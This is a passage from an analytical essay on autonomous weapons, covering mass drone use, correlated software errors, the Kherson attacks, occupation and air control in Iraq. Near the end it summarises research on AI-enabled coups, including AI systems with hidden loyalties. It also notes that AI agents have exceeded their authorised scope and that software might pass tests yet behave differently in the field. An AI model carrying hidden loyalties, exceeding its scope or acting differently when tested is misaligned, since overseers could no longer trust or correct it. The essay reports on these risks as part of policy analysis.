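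*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) offers a more modest version of the idea. It treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. A society could give an AI system a duty to pay for harm without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. The paper draws on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach.

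This makes sense for their main example, an AI program that earns money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. It adds little for a military drone, which has an owner and no money of its own. A court that seized the drone would be taking the state's property, and could achieve the same result by ordering the state to pay. If a future AI could understand the law and care about punishment, there might be a case for making it a defendant too, but that would be no reason to release the people who sent it to fight.

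### What an investigator needs

The log of an attack shows what the drone detected and did. To judge the people involved, an investigator also needs records from long before the launch.

| Person or body | Records | Question they help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Corporal | Screen recording, workload, training file | Could she have seen the farmers and stopped the attack? |
| Captain | Launch order, intelligence reports, warnings received, other aircraft available | What did she know, and what could she have checked? |
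| Engineer | Training images, labels, test results | Did the tests include people carrying tools? |
| Manufacturer | Contract, specifications, fault reports sent to the army | Did it disclose what it knew? |
| State | Legal review, conditions of approval, waivers, earlier incidents | Did it approve this use, and did it act on past errors? |

Investigators of an autonomous attack can rerun the software on the stored images if they have the same version, whereas those who went to Kunduz could not have the gunship crew relive the night exactly as it was. By replacing the pipe with a hoe or changing the light, they can find out whether the software makes this mistake regularly. If it does, the question is why the tests missed it. To make these reruns possible, the army must preserve the exact version used, which is easy to lose when developers send out updates every week, and keep a copy outside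 the unit under investigation.

Independent investigations are harder to secure than data. The December 2025 draft would have required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents, so an army could still investigate itself, as the American military did after Kunduz.

Malik and colleagues propose an outside check on cyber weapons that act autonomously. A government would have 72 hours after authorising the use of such a weapon to notify a legislative committee with access to secret material. The committee could then hold a closed session to question the people who had reviewed the weapon. They think false testimony would be hard to sustain under repeated questioning, although they know of no direct test of this. They examined oversight bodies in six democracies, including the United States, Britain and India, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such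 a notification today. The law that gives a committee access to secrets often excludes information about particular operations.

The same arrangement could work for drones if legislatures first changed those laws. Soon after the drone's approval, a committee could have asked the reviewers whether the 3,000 test flights had included anyone carrying a hoe or a pipe.

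## What does mass use mean for civilians?

The drone in the farmers' case killed four people because it mistook a pipe for a mortar. An army that doesn't need a pilot for each drone could release 10,000 of the same model in a day. The danger to civilians then depends on both how many drones the army releases and how well each one works.

### A million weapons without a million soldiers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Robots in war* (2016) that a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and that those soldiers need almost a whole state behind them. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to buy and program them. Russell concluded that they would be a new kind of weapon of mass destruction that favours terrorists and criminals over governments.

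In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill the people they are sent to find. In the film, the manufacturer claims that $25 million worth of the drones could wipe out half a city. Russell told Crowder (2017) that he wanted to show how such weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

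An army with *D* drones a day and *P* pilots who each fly *k* missions a day can make at most *D* or *kP* attacks a day, whichever is smaller. Autonomy removes the limit *kP*, so only drone production limits the number of attacks.

For a large army at war, however, *kP* may not be much of a limit. Ukraine planned to make 8 to 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2026, according to a serving soldier and former member of parliament quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). A pilot flies these small aircraft through a camera feed. Nine million a year is about 25,000 a day, which 2,500 pilots could use up by flying ten missions each. Autonomy matters more to an attacker who has money but few people, or who wants 10,000 drones in the air at once, which would otherwise take 10,000 pilots.

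Even that attacker needs more than a handful of helpers, because people have to store, move and launch the weapons. If this took five minutes of work per drone, 10,000 drones would take more than 800 hours.

Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on unconventional weapons, argued in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that governments should classify armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. Like Russell, he argued that a big enough swarm can pass any threshold for mass casualties. He also argued that swarms are inherently indiscriminate, because people cannot control thousands of drones at once and software cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

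The second reason is hard to reconcile with the film, whose drones kill exactly the people they were sent to kill. Russell also fears an attack that wipes out an entire ethnic group, which would require discriminating between people. The case for the label therefore depends mainly on numbers. Accuracy matters less. Russell told Crowder that a drone like those in the film would need to be only 90 per cent reliable, or even 50 per cent. Someone who wants to kill civilians can accept error rates that should stop an army from using a weapon near them.

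### Scharre's reply and the figures since

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, answered the film in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (December 2017). He called it effective propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. According to the extracts in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he objected to its assumptions that governments would mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody would have an effective defence, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He wrote that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the film's drones.

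Part of the first objection is now out of date. Ukraine's defence minister expected the armed forces to receive three million FPV drones in 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as the year before (Zadorozhnyy, 2025, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*). In October 2026 the ministry said that drone deliveries so far that year were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025 (Kyiv Independent, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Independent estimates show much slower growth, from about 4 million Ukrainian drones of all kinds in 2025 to 5 to 6 million in 2026 (TechRadar, *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*). The same article cites a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of 1.2 to 1.8 million a year for Russia. By any of these figures, governments now mass-produce small lethal drones,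 but they make them for the battlefield, and people pilot most of them.

Limits on range and payload still make the film's scenario less plausible. A drone that fits in a hand has room for only a small battery and a small charge, so someone must bring it close to its victims, and a closed door may stop it. A drone that can cross a country has to be much larger, which makes it more expensive and easier to detect. Russia launched 6,473 Shahed-type long-range drones at Ukraine in October 2026, a rate of about 78,000 a year, or roughly one-twentieth of its estimated drone production.

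Defences stop most of these larger drones, but many still get through. Ukraine's General Staff said its forces destroyed 4,859 of the 6,473, or 75 per cent, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). They stopped 89 per cent of the conventional drones but only 66 per cent of the faster, jet-powered ones. From 22 to 28 November, they reported stopping about 83 per cent of more than 1,900 drones, and 77 per cent of the jet-powered ones, according to UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. UNN's *In November, air defense forces destroyed over 9.7 thousand enemy air targets* (2025) reported 2,939 Shaheds destroyed in November 2025 but not how many Russia had launched, so it can't be used to calculate an interception rate.

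All these figures come from one side in the war, and the November ones include cheap decoys. A drone that is shot down can still kill people below, as falling fragments killed a woman in Kyiv that same week. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* reported that fog, heavy attacks and a shortage of missiles weaken the defence. Russia's air defences have had trouble too. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) describes how Ukrainian strikes on refineries and transport far behind the front forced Moscow to overhaul them.

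An interception rate measured in one attack may not hold in a bigger one. If a city's defenders can stop at most 250 drones in a night, they can stop all of 200 but only 2.5 per cent of 10,000. The published rates also don't cover small short-range drones, which need different defences, such as nets and jammers. Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure to large swarms, and that defenders would need their own drones in place almost everywhere an enemy might attack.

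A huge attack could kill hundreds of people even against good defences. If an attacker launched 10,000 drones and defenders stopped 83 per cent, 1,700 would arrive, and at 50 per cent reliability about 850 would kill their targets. That would be one of the worst massacres of recent decades, though the toll would be far below half a city. It would be much higher in a city with no defences ready. Deaths can therefore grow with production, as Russell argues, but defences can limit them, as Scharre argues. In a longer study, Kallenborn concludes that swarms could be effective mass-casualty weapons but would probably be a poor strategic deterrent. A government can hope to stop many of the drones, but it has little hope of stopping a large nuclear attack.

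### Independent errors and shared faults

Mass use also matters when an army is trying to obey the law. Ronald Arkin argues that machines could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, but he compares the two in the same situations. Russell objects that this is like assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they once threw spears. If soldiers make 1,000 attacks and 2 per cent are wrongful, that is 20 wrongful attacks. If machines halve that rate but make 10,000 attacks, the total is 100.

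How those 100 errors arise matters as much as the average. If each of the 10,000 attacks independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongful, the total will nearly always be close to 100. But the weapons might instead all run software with the same hidden fault, with a 1 per cent chance that conditions on the day trigger it in all of them. The average is still 100, but on any given day either none of the attacks is wrongful or all 10,000 are.

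| 10,000 attacks | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Result 99 times in 100 | About 75 to 125 | 0 |
| Result the other time | Slightly outside that range | 10,000 |

Real weapons fall between these extremes, and even a slight correlation between their errors makes the total much less predictable. If *n* attacks each have an error rate *q*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two errors, the variance of the total is *nq*(1 − *q*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. In this example, the standard deviation is about 10 wrongful attacks with no correlation and about 100 with a correlation of 0.01.

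Copied software is the most obvious source of correlated errors, but there are others. An enemy who finds a way to deceive one drone can deceive every copy. Swarms add another risk because their drones share information. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Kallenborn points out that one drone in a swarm of 10,000 could pass its mistake to all the others. He also worries that drones could each read their own small piece of information correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion together.

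A commander who knows only the average error rate therefore doesn't know the risk she is taking. Her weapons might perform perfectly in 50 operations and then attack refugees on every road in the 51st. She would learn little more by testing more copies of the same software in the same weather.

Capping the number of attacks between checks would limit the damage, but it would also prevent an army from attacking all at once. The army could instead divide its fleet among ten separately developed programs. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails rises to almost 10 per cent, but a failure would usually affect 1,000 attacks instead of 10,000. That is a sensible trade-off if the programs fail independently, but ten programs trained on the same images may well share a fault.

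People can also fail together when they all follow the same bad order or rely on the same bad map. But each of them has some chance of noticing the mistake and refusing to act on it.

### Piloted drones in Kherson

That chance of refusal did little to protect civilians in Kherson, a region of southern Ukraine where the front follows the Dnipro River. Russian drones have attacked people on the Ukrainian-held bank since July 2024, in Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of riverfront, according to UN Geneva (2025). The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine concluded in *They are hunting us* (2025) that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity, and that the primary purpose of the attacks was to spread terror.

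Russian operators flew the drones and watched their victims through cameras, so these were not autonomous weapons. By May 2025 the drones had killed nearly 150 civilians and wounded hundreds, according to official Ukrainian figures cited by the commission. The operators also targeted ambulances. Telegram channels linked to the units published hundreds of videos from the drones, and the commission said the footage "leaves no doubt that they intended to target civilians", as NDTV's *Crimes Against Humanity* reported. The commission inferred an organisational policy from how often the attacks recurred over more than ten months, across a wide area.

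In October 2025 the commission extended its findings to parts of the Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv regions. It found a coordinated policy to drive civilians out, which amounted to the crime against humanity of forcible transfer, according to the Washington Examiner's *UN report accuses Russia of crimes against humanity in Kherson drone strikes*. Short-range drones had killed more than 200 civilians and injured 2,000 in the three regions in a year, according to estimates based on local authorities' data. Antena 3's *Te duci la culcare fără să știi dacă vei fi ucis* reports that Dima Olifirenko, 22, heard a drone as his bus stopped and expected it to chase the bus. The drone stayed when the bus left, and its explosion wounded him in the face.

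The commission examined more than 500 videos and conducted over 200 interviews for this second report. Russia denies deliberately targeting civilians and does not cooperate with the commission. The commission also investigated alleged Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians in the Russian-held part of Kherson, but could not corroborate them without access and information from Russia, so the record covers Russian attacks far better than alleged Ukrainian ones. In September 2026 the commission's chair, Erik Møse, said that civilian casualties from drones near the front had risen again (Pitsuriak and Kovalenko, 2026).

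The killings in Kherson are strong evidence that a person in the loop does not protect civilians if that person, or the army behind him, wants to attack them. Meaningful human control would not have prevented the killings, because the operators understood the weapon and used it as they intended. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered the attacks either, but obedience to existing rules would have helped.

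But the case also gives a reason to keep people involved. The operators' videos helped the commission establish intent. The Russian drone that probably picked its own target in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 transmitted nothing, so there was no feed to record or publish. An army with a policy like the one in Kherson could also attack more people with the same number of soldiers if it no longer needed a pilot for each attack.

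Large attacks on infrastructure can harm many more civilians than the explosions do directly. Interfax-Ukraine's *UN Commission of Inquiry* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the UN commission described Russian waves of hundreds of drones and missiles against Ukraine's energy system. Millions of people went without heat, power or water for long periods in a winter when temperatures fell to minus 21 °C. The commission attributed this to state policy and said the commanders knew how vital the heating plants were. Recognition software would not have protected those people, because the attackers meant to hit the plants.

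### Iran and Sudan

Much less is known about the 2026 war in Iran. American commanders acknowledged using AI tools to sort data and said that people made the final decisions about targets. By their account, these were decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. For example, public evidence does not appear to settle how a girls' school in Minab came to be hit on the first day of the war, in a strike that killed many children. It remains unclear whether software helped to put the building on a target list, or what the person who approved the strike had checked.

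Human approval of each strike offers limited reassurance, as the dispute over Lavender in Gaza showed. If software lets a staff propose ten times as many targets at the same error rate, it will also produce ten times as many mistaken proposals, and reviewers will have less time to catch each mistake. Investigators would need the target records and review times to find out whether this happened in Iran, and the American military has not published them in full.

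Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, have been at war since April 2023, and both attack with drones. In September 2025 a drone struck a mosque in El Fasher during prayers and killed dozens of people. Drones have clearly harmed civilians, but no published investigation appears to show that any drone in Sudan chose its own target. A drone that flies to coordinates entered before launch does not select its own target. The war therefore provides evidence about cheap air power used by forces that face few consequences, but little about machine decisions.

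### When machines react to machines

An error can also spread to the enemy's weapons. Suppose two navies have armed drones following each other through a disputed strait, each set to return fire within half a second. A drone on one side misreads a sharp turn as an attack and shoots. The other side's drones correctly identify this as a real attack and fire back. If an officer needs a minute to understand what is happening, the drones may have responded to each other up to 120 times by then, and may have started a war that neither government wanted.

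Scharre was sceptical about *Slaughterbots* but takes this danger seriously. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he compared it to the flash crashes that trading programs have caused. In May 2010, for instance, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges now use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. No comparable authority can halt a war, or undo deaths as an exchange can cancel trades.

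Competition makes the problem worse, because an army that prefers to keep people in control may feel forced to speed up if its enemy's machines make faster decisions, even poorer ones. Scharre adds that commanders can give people ambiguous orders, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and trust them to work out what that means. He is not confident that an AI system would understand the consequences as a person would. His example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose new warning system reported five American missiles in 1983. Petrov distrusted the system and doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he correctly reported a malfunction.

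Scharre expects large-scale combat at speeds beyond human control to be decades away, so there is no real case to study. The most relevant evidence is probably a war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The game was set in a future crisis in East Asia where autonomous systems were widely used, and their speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

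One game shows that such a path to war is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Its organizers had to decide how machines that did not exist would behave, and its players risked nothing by escalating. In other games, Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) found that players responded less aggressively to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. Drones may therefore make a single incident less dangerous as long as people choose the response, but the risk Scharre describes arises when machines choose it.

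Armies can reduce that risk by limiting how a machine may respond to an attack. A ship's gun allowed to shoot down incoming missiles, but not to attack the ship that fired them, cannot escalate a clash much by itself, whereas a system allowed to strike launchers inside another country can. Such limits matter most in a tense peace, when forces are close together and a mistake could begin a war. They matter less in Ukraine, where the armies already fire at each other all day and an extra exchange between drones changes little.

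### Access by armed groups

An armed group that wants to kill a few people gains little from autonomy. Russell told Crowder that anyone using a few dozen drones might as well have people pilot them, since human pilots were still more effective. He said autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands of drones. Kallenborn's closest real example of a rebel swarm attack involved ten crude drones launched at a Russian base in Syria in January 2018. Russia said it defeated them, while a rebel movement claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher. There is little evidence of the damage.

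Scharre accepts that governments cannot stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology is already too common. But he argues that governments can keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could not organise a large coordinated attack. Choussat (2026) is more worried, arguing that drones could threaten civilians indiscriminately well before they can pick out hardened military targets, so the groups least concerned with accuracy could use them first. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly easy for armed groups and criminals to get unless states prohibit them.

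Scharre's confidence about military stocks is less convincing now than it was in 2017. If a country makes eight million drones in a year and loses track of one in a thousand, 8,000 are missing. The danger may grow after a war, when an army has warehouses full of drones and less reason to guard them. But drones become less useful faster than rifles, because batteries decay and jamming techniques change.

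Armed groups backed by a government are a more immediate concern. Sudan's army blamed the Rapid Support Forces for drone attacks in May 2025 on Port Sudan, hundreds of kilometres from the front. A group that can obtain long-range drones in wartime could obtain autonomous ones by the same route once its suppliers have them. An isolated cell is much less likely to assemble and launch 10,000 weapons unnoticed, and governments and manufacturers have the best chance of detecting large purchases.

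## Do machine forces make imperial war easier?

Governments can build drone fleets that an isolated cell could not, and some may use them for conquest. Imperial wars, fought to rule another population, have always needed soldiers. This has restrained rulers because soldiers are scarce, their deaths reduce support for the government at home, and they can refuse orders. Opponents of autonomous weapons can argue that a state able to manufacture its army escapes these limits and will conquer more. The argument is weakest on the scarcity of soldiers, because much of the work of holding a country is not fighting.

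### Half a million people

Planners often estimate the size of an occupying force from the number of inhabitants, not the number of guerrillas. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) explains that most of the force protects people and cuts off any help they might give the insurgents. Quinlivan counted the soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in past operations. His ratios give very different totals for a country of 25 million, roughly Iraq's population in 2003.

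| Operation | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | Equivalent for 25 million people |
|---|---|---|
| US constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 55,000 |
| Indian campaign in Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | about 140,000 |
| US intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 165,000 |
| Malaya in 1952, and Northern Ireland | about 20 | 500,000 |

Quinlivan's 1995 article does not contain the rule often credited to it, that occupiers need 20 people per 1,000 inhabitants, and he called his cases suggestive, not definitive. He went further in a later article, quoted in OxBlog's *Three Not So Easy Pieces* (2003), writing that successful strategies for controlling a population had needed at least 20 per 1,000. According to the foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, a US Army history, the figure rests on questionable assumptions. Germany needed far fewer people because hardly anyone resisted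 after the surrender, but 500,000 is still a sensible planning figure for a country that does resist. The United States had 150,000 troops in Iraq when Baghdad fell, or 6 per 1,000, and many analysts later said it should have sent two or three times as many, according to the Cato Institute's *Rightsizing U.S. Ground Forces*.

Soldiers also need time at home between tours. If a fraction *f* of an army is abroad at any time on tours of *t* months, each soldier gets *t*(1/*f* − 1) months between tours. With a fifth of the army abroad on six-month tours, that is 24 months. Keeping 500,000 people in the country on these terms takes an army of 2.5 million, nearly twice the entire active-duty American military. Machines need repairs but not two years at home between tours, so for each machine that does one deployed soldier's job, the army needs five fewer soldiers.

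Machines could plausibly watch a border, patrol a pipeline, drive supply convoys, guard a depot and attack an insurgent convoy within minutes. But an occupier also has to find out who shot the mayor, whether an informer is settling a family feud, who owns a disputed field and which old officials to keep. Software can translate and search records, but it is much less likely to persuade a frightened witness to come forward.

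The force in Malaya gives a rough idea of the split. Quinlivan counted just over 111,000 full-time members, including 29,800 regular police and 41,300 special constables. If machines had done all the soldiers' work, there would still have been 13 police and constables per 1,000 inhabitants. At that ratio, the occupier would need about 320,000 people in the country of 25 million. Many special constables guarded mines and rubber estates, a job machines might also do. Even without special constables, the occupier would need about 135,000 police, as well as judges, administrators and mechanics to keep the machines running.

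Machines could cut the human force by perhaps a third to almost three-quarters, but an occupier that wants to govern still needs many people, most of whom have usually been locals. If locals won't serve, the occupier can use drones to punish the population but not to collect taxes or run courts.

Some conquerors, though, do not want to govern. One that wants only a copper mine and the railway to the coast could fence them off with machines as guards and leave everyone outside to look after themselves. One that wants the land without its people could use drones to drive them out, as Russian operators did along the Dnipro. Autonomous weapons remove most of the shortage of soldiers in these cases, which are also the worst for civilians.

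Even a conqueror that wants to govern may come to rely on force because it has plenty of it. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, a later reassessment of the ratios, concludes that campaigns abroad need more troops per inhabitant when they coerce the population than when they try to win it over. An army short of soldiers therefore has a practical reason to seek consent, but that reason weakens if the army can order another 20,000 drones.

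### Air control in Iraq

Britain tried to replace soldiers with machines in Iraq after the First World War. It had taken the country, then usually called Mesopotamia, from the Ottoman Empire, and in 1919 it kept 25,000 British and 80,000 Indian troops there. By early 1920 the occupation was costing about £18 million a year, according to the historian David Omissi. Winston Churchill, the minister for war and air, asked Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), whether aircraft could control the country with as few as 4,000 British and 10,000 Indian soldiers, and offered to add £5 million or £6 million to the RAF's budget. Trenchard accepted, partly because he needed a peacetime role to keep the new service independent.

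Those figures were meant to promote a scheme that had not started. Any plan that sent home nearly nine-tenths of the 1919 garrison would have saved money, so the question was whether aircraft could keep order without those troops. In the summer of 1920 a revolt over taxes spread along the Euphrates, and at its height the rebels had about 131,000 men. Britain had to bring in a division from India. Aylmer Haldane, the commander in Iraq, praised the aircraft for reconnaissance and close support but denied that they alone could force determined tribes to submit. Arnold Wilson, the senior civil official, blamed the reduced garrison and also suspected that earlier bombing had caused some of the resentment.

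Britain adopted air control in 1921. Aircraft bombed villages and tribes that attacked British communications, sheltered rebels or refused to pay crushing taxes. *Drones* (Satia, 2014), a history of the policy, says that a hundred casualties in one operation were not unusual, and that pilots quite often bombed the wrong town. Arthur Harris, who later commanded Britain's bombers against Germany, reported in 1924 that four or five aircraft could practically wipe out a large village within 45 minutes and kill or injure a third of its inhabitants.

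The Air Ministry answered complaints about accuracy by arguing that accuracy hardly mattered, because villagers who heard an aircraft would each believe that its crew was watching them, and fear would keep them obedient. The crews usually weren't watching them, but a fleet of drones with cameras and recognition software could come much closer to watching everyone. In 1932 the British high commissioner defended the bombers by saying that the tribes were heavily armed and all Iraqi men were potential fighters. An army that built this assumption into an autonomous weapon's target profile would make every man a target.

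The British government had few ways of finding out how many people the RAF killed. Satia describes how officials censored press reports, severely restricted travel to Iraq and gave servicemen no decorations for their work there. A few members of Parliament kept asking where the RAF had bombed, why, and whether it had killed anyone. Officials themselves treated casualty figures as guesswork. According to Satia, the scheme's low cost was also meant to keep taxpayers from asking questions. A government today could know much more, because drones can record what they attack, but it would also control the recordings.

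British officials raised the possibility of air control over strikers and the Irish but never used it in the British Isles, according to MERIP's *Omissi, Air Power and Colonial Control* (1992), a review of Omissi's book. Trenchard told Parliament in 1930 that many of the tribesmen had "no objection to being killed", which no minister could have said about British voters.

Satia considers air control a failure, and it did fail to deliver the all-seeing surveillance its designers had promised. Its political record is more mixed. The RAF stayed in Iraq until the revolution of 1958, and its bombers helped keep a friendly monarchy in power. But the aircraft relied on people on the ground to hold the country. An Iraqi government ran the administration, local recruits and armoured cars patrolled, and British intelligence officers lived among the tribes to choose which villages to bomb. The case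 supports the fear that machines make cheap punishment possible, but gives much less support to the idea that they can replace the people who govern.

### Deaths at home

Peter Singer, an American writer on military technology, argues that leaders treat war less seriously "when politicians can avoid the political consequences of the condolence letter", as quoted in The American Prospect. Grégoire Chamayou, a French philosopher, developed a similar argument in *A Theory of the Drone* (2013), drawing on Immanuel Kant's view that citizens who must fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one. If the state no longer has to risk their lives, they lose much of their reason to object. Chamayou also thinks war turns into a kind of hunting when only one side can be killed, because soldiers' licence to kill each other rests partly on the danger they share.

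Long before drones, empires limited the number of bereaved families at home by using colonial and foreign soldiers. About three-quarters of the British garrison in Iraq in 1919 was Indian, so most of the soldiers who died there left no family with a vote in Britain. France used its Foreign Legion in a similar way. Autonomous weapons allow states that have no colonies to recruit from to limit deaths among their own citizens too.

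Survey experiments can test part of the argument. In an early one, according to Lawfare, James Igoe Walsh recruited 1,248 Americans online and randomly assigned each a hypothetical news story. He tested whether using drones changed support for military force, as well as the effects of the chance of success and the likely number of civilian deaths. Random assignment makes comparisons between the groups fairly reliable. But Walsh recruited whoever was convenient, so the results are weak evidence of how many Americans would support a given war.

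*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke 2018) reports a larger set of experiments on Americans. According to the publisher's summary, drones have had "important but nuanced effects" on support for using force, which is a more cautious claim than Singer's. Reading a story about a strike also differs from living through the tenth year of an occupation, when voters may be tired of the expense even if none of their soldiers are dying. And the drones in these debates had human pilots. A voter who worries only about her own side's deaths has little reason to care whether a pilot in Nevada or a computer selects the target, so autonomy itself may add little to the effect on public support. Autonomy matters more for letting a government fight on a larger scale without calling up more people.

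### Soldiers who would not fire

A ruler who wants soldiers to shoot civilians cannot be sure they will. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In Peshawar in April 1930, two platoons of the Royal Garhwal Rifles, an Indian regiment under British command, refused orders to act against protesters. The soldiers were Hindus and most of the protesters were Muslims, so shared religion does not explain the refusal.

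Soldiers have also often obeyed. In Amritsar in 1919, a British officer, Reginald Dyer, ordered about 50 men of the Indian Army to fire into an unarmed crowd. They fired for roughly ten minutes and killed 379 people by the official count. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against demonstrators. His superiors removed him, and the army went in without him and killed hundreds of people at least. Even in Peshawar, other troops had already fired on a crowd.

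These cases suggest that a refusal stops a massacre only if many soldiers join it or the ruler has nobody to replace them. If 100 of 1,000 soldiers refuse, the ruler still has 900. The threat of refusal matters more than actual refusals, because a ruler who does not know whether 100 or 900 will disobey may never give the order. But this threat probably protects foreigners less than fellow citizens. Air Commodore Lionel Charlton, the RAF's senior staff officer in Iraq, gave up his post in protest at the bombing of villages, and the bombing continued.

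Autonomous weapons would remove most of the people who could refuse orders. An occupier that replaced 300,000 soldiers with machines might need 5,000 technicians and commanders to run them, and it could choose them all for their loyalty. Each would have more power than a rifleman, since one technician might be able to shut down a whole fleet, but the government could watch 5,000 people much more closely than 300,000.

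The same machines could be used at home. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. They describe three routes. A head of state could have AI systems built to be openly loyal to him. Someone could hide secret loyalties in systems that appear to serve the state. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

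Spain is an older example of an imperial army being turned on the home country. In 1936 Francisco Franco brought the Army of Africa, which included thousands of Moroccan troops, from Morocco to Spain to fight the elected government. The Moroccans had few ties to the people they fought, and machines have no ties to anyone. Voters therefore have reason to ask who can give orders to a machine force built to hold down a distant population, even if they feel safe from it.

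### Software that refuses illegal orders

Engineers might be able to build machines that refuse some orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should serve the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". A human official who breaks the law may face prison or a lawsuit, while a henchman would consider only the legal risk to its boss. The proposal concerns agents that can read and reason about law as well as an expert. The small computer in an attack drone could not do that, so the refusal would have to come from the software that commands the fleet.

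Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds support in Spanish law for the idea that an AI agent could have legal duties without being a legal person, but questions whether the proposal is technically feasible. One difficulty is that a program might refuse every illegal order in a test exercise and still carry one out in the field. AI agents have already exceeded their authorised scope. A government that wanted software to obey illegal orders could also retrain it after it passed inspection.

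O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by secretly stopping his medicine, and the prisoner loses part of his sight. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If the warden is an AI agent, he may have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person and the state can be immune from claims. People under occupation are often in a similar position.

Perfectly obedient software would still need someone to say what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that, under American law, an agent might predict how a court would rule. They acknowledge that many rules binding the executive never come before a court, and leave open whether an agent could reject the president's interpretation.

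This problem is much worse in an occupied country. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, an occupier must respect the laws already in force unless it is absolutely prevented from doing so. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 lets it suspend criminal laws that threaten its security, issue its own rules and use its own military courts to try people who break them. An agent that predicted court rulings would therefore often predict the rulings of the occupier's officers. The occupier may also deny that it is an occupier. Russia claims the Ukrainian regions it holds as Russian territory and applies Russian law there, so software built to follow Russian law would treat a Ukrainian who resists as a criminal.

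Law-following software would still be useful where the rule is clear and the occupier has accepted it. British pilots in Iraq bombed villages for not paying their taxes. The Geneva Convention now forbids collective punishment, so such software should refuse to do the same. It would do little against oppression that the occupier has made legal, such as endless curfews, whereas a human soldier can be ashamed to carry out even an order he finds lawful.

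### Drones for the resistance

People under occupation can buy drones too. At roughly $500 each, 10,000 small attack drones cost $5 million, less than many armies pay for one tank. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, resistance groups armed commercial drones and used them to help capture army posts. They lost this advantage when the army responded with jammers and large numbers of its own drones.

Cheap drones are most dangerous to the people an occupier cannot replace with machines. Its soldiers may be safe operating weapons remotely, but its police, judges and tax collectors have to meet the public. If 135,000 police work from 2,000 stations, the occupier has to defend all 2,000 every day, while the resistance can concentrate 50 drones on one. Local recruits may resign after a few such attacks, which would again leave the occupier with a force that can only punish. This is a strong reason to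 doubt that machines will make a hostile country easy to govern.

The prospect of resistance is a weaker reason to expect fewer wars. A resistance movement needs parts, explosives and somewhere to assemble them, and these are much harder to get without a friendly country across the border. Leaders also misjudge how much resistance they will meet, and an army of machines may make a quick victory look more likely than it is.

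The best humanitarian case for machine forces is Arkin's argument that they might commit fewer crimes of anger. In Haditha in November 2005, American Marines killed 24 Iraqi civilians after a roadside bomb killed one of their comrades. A machine would not take revenge, loot or rape. Since soldiers in long occupations meet civilians daily and often come to hate them, using machines instead could spare many people.

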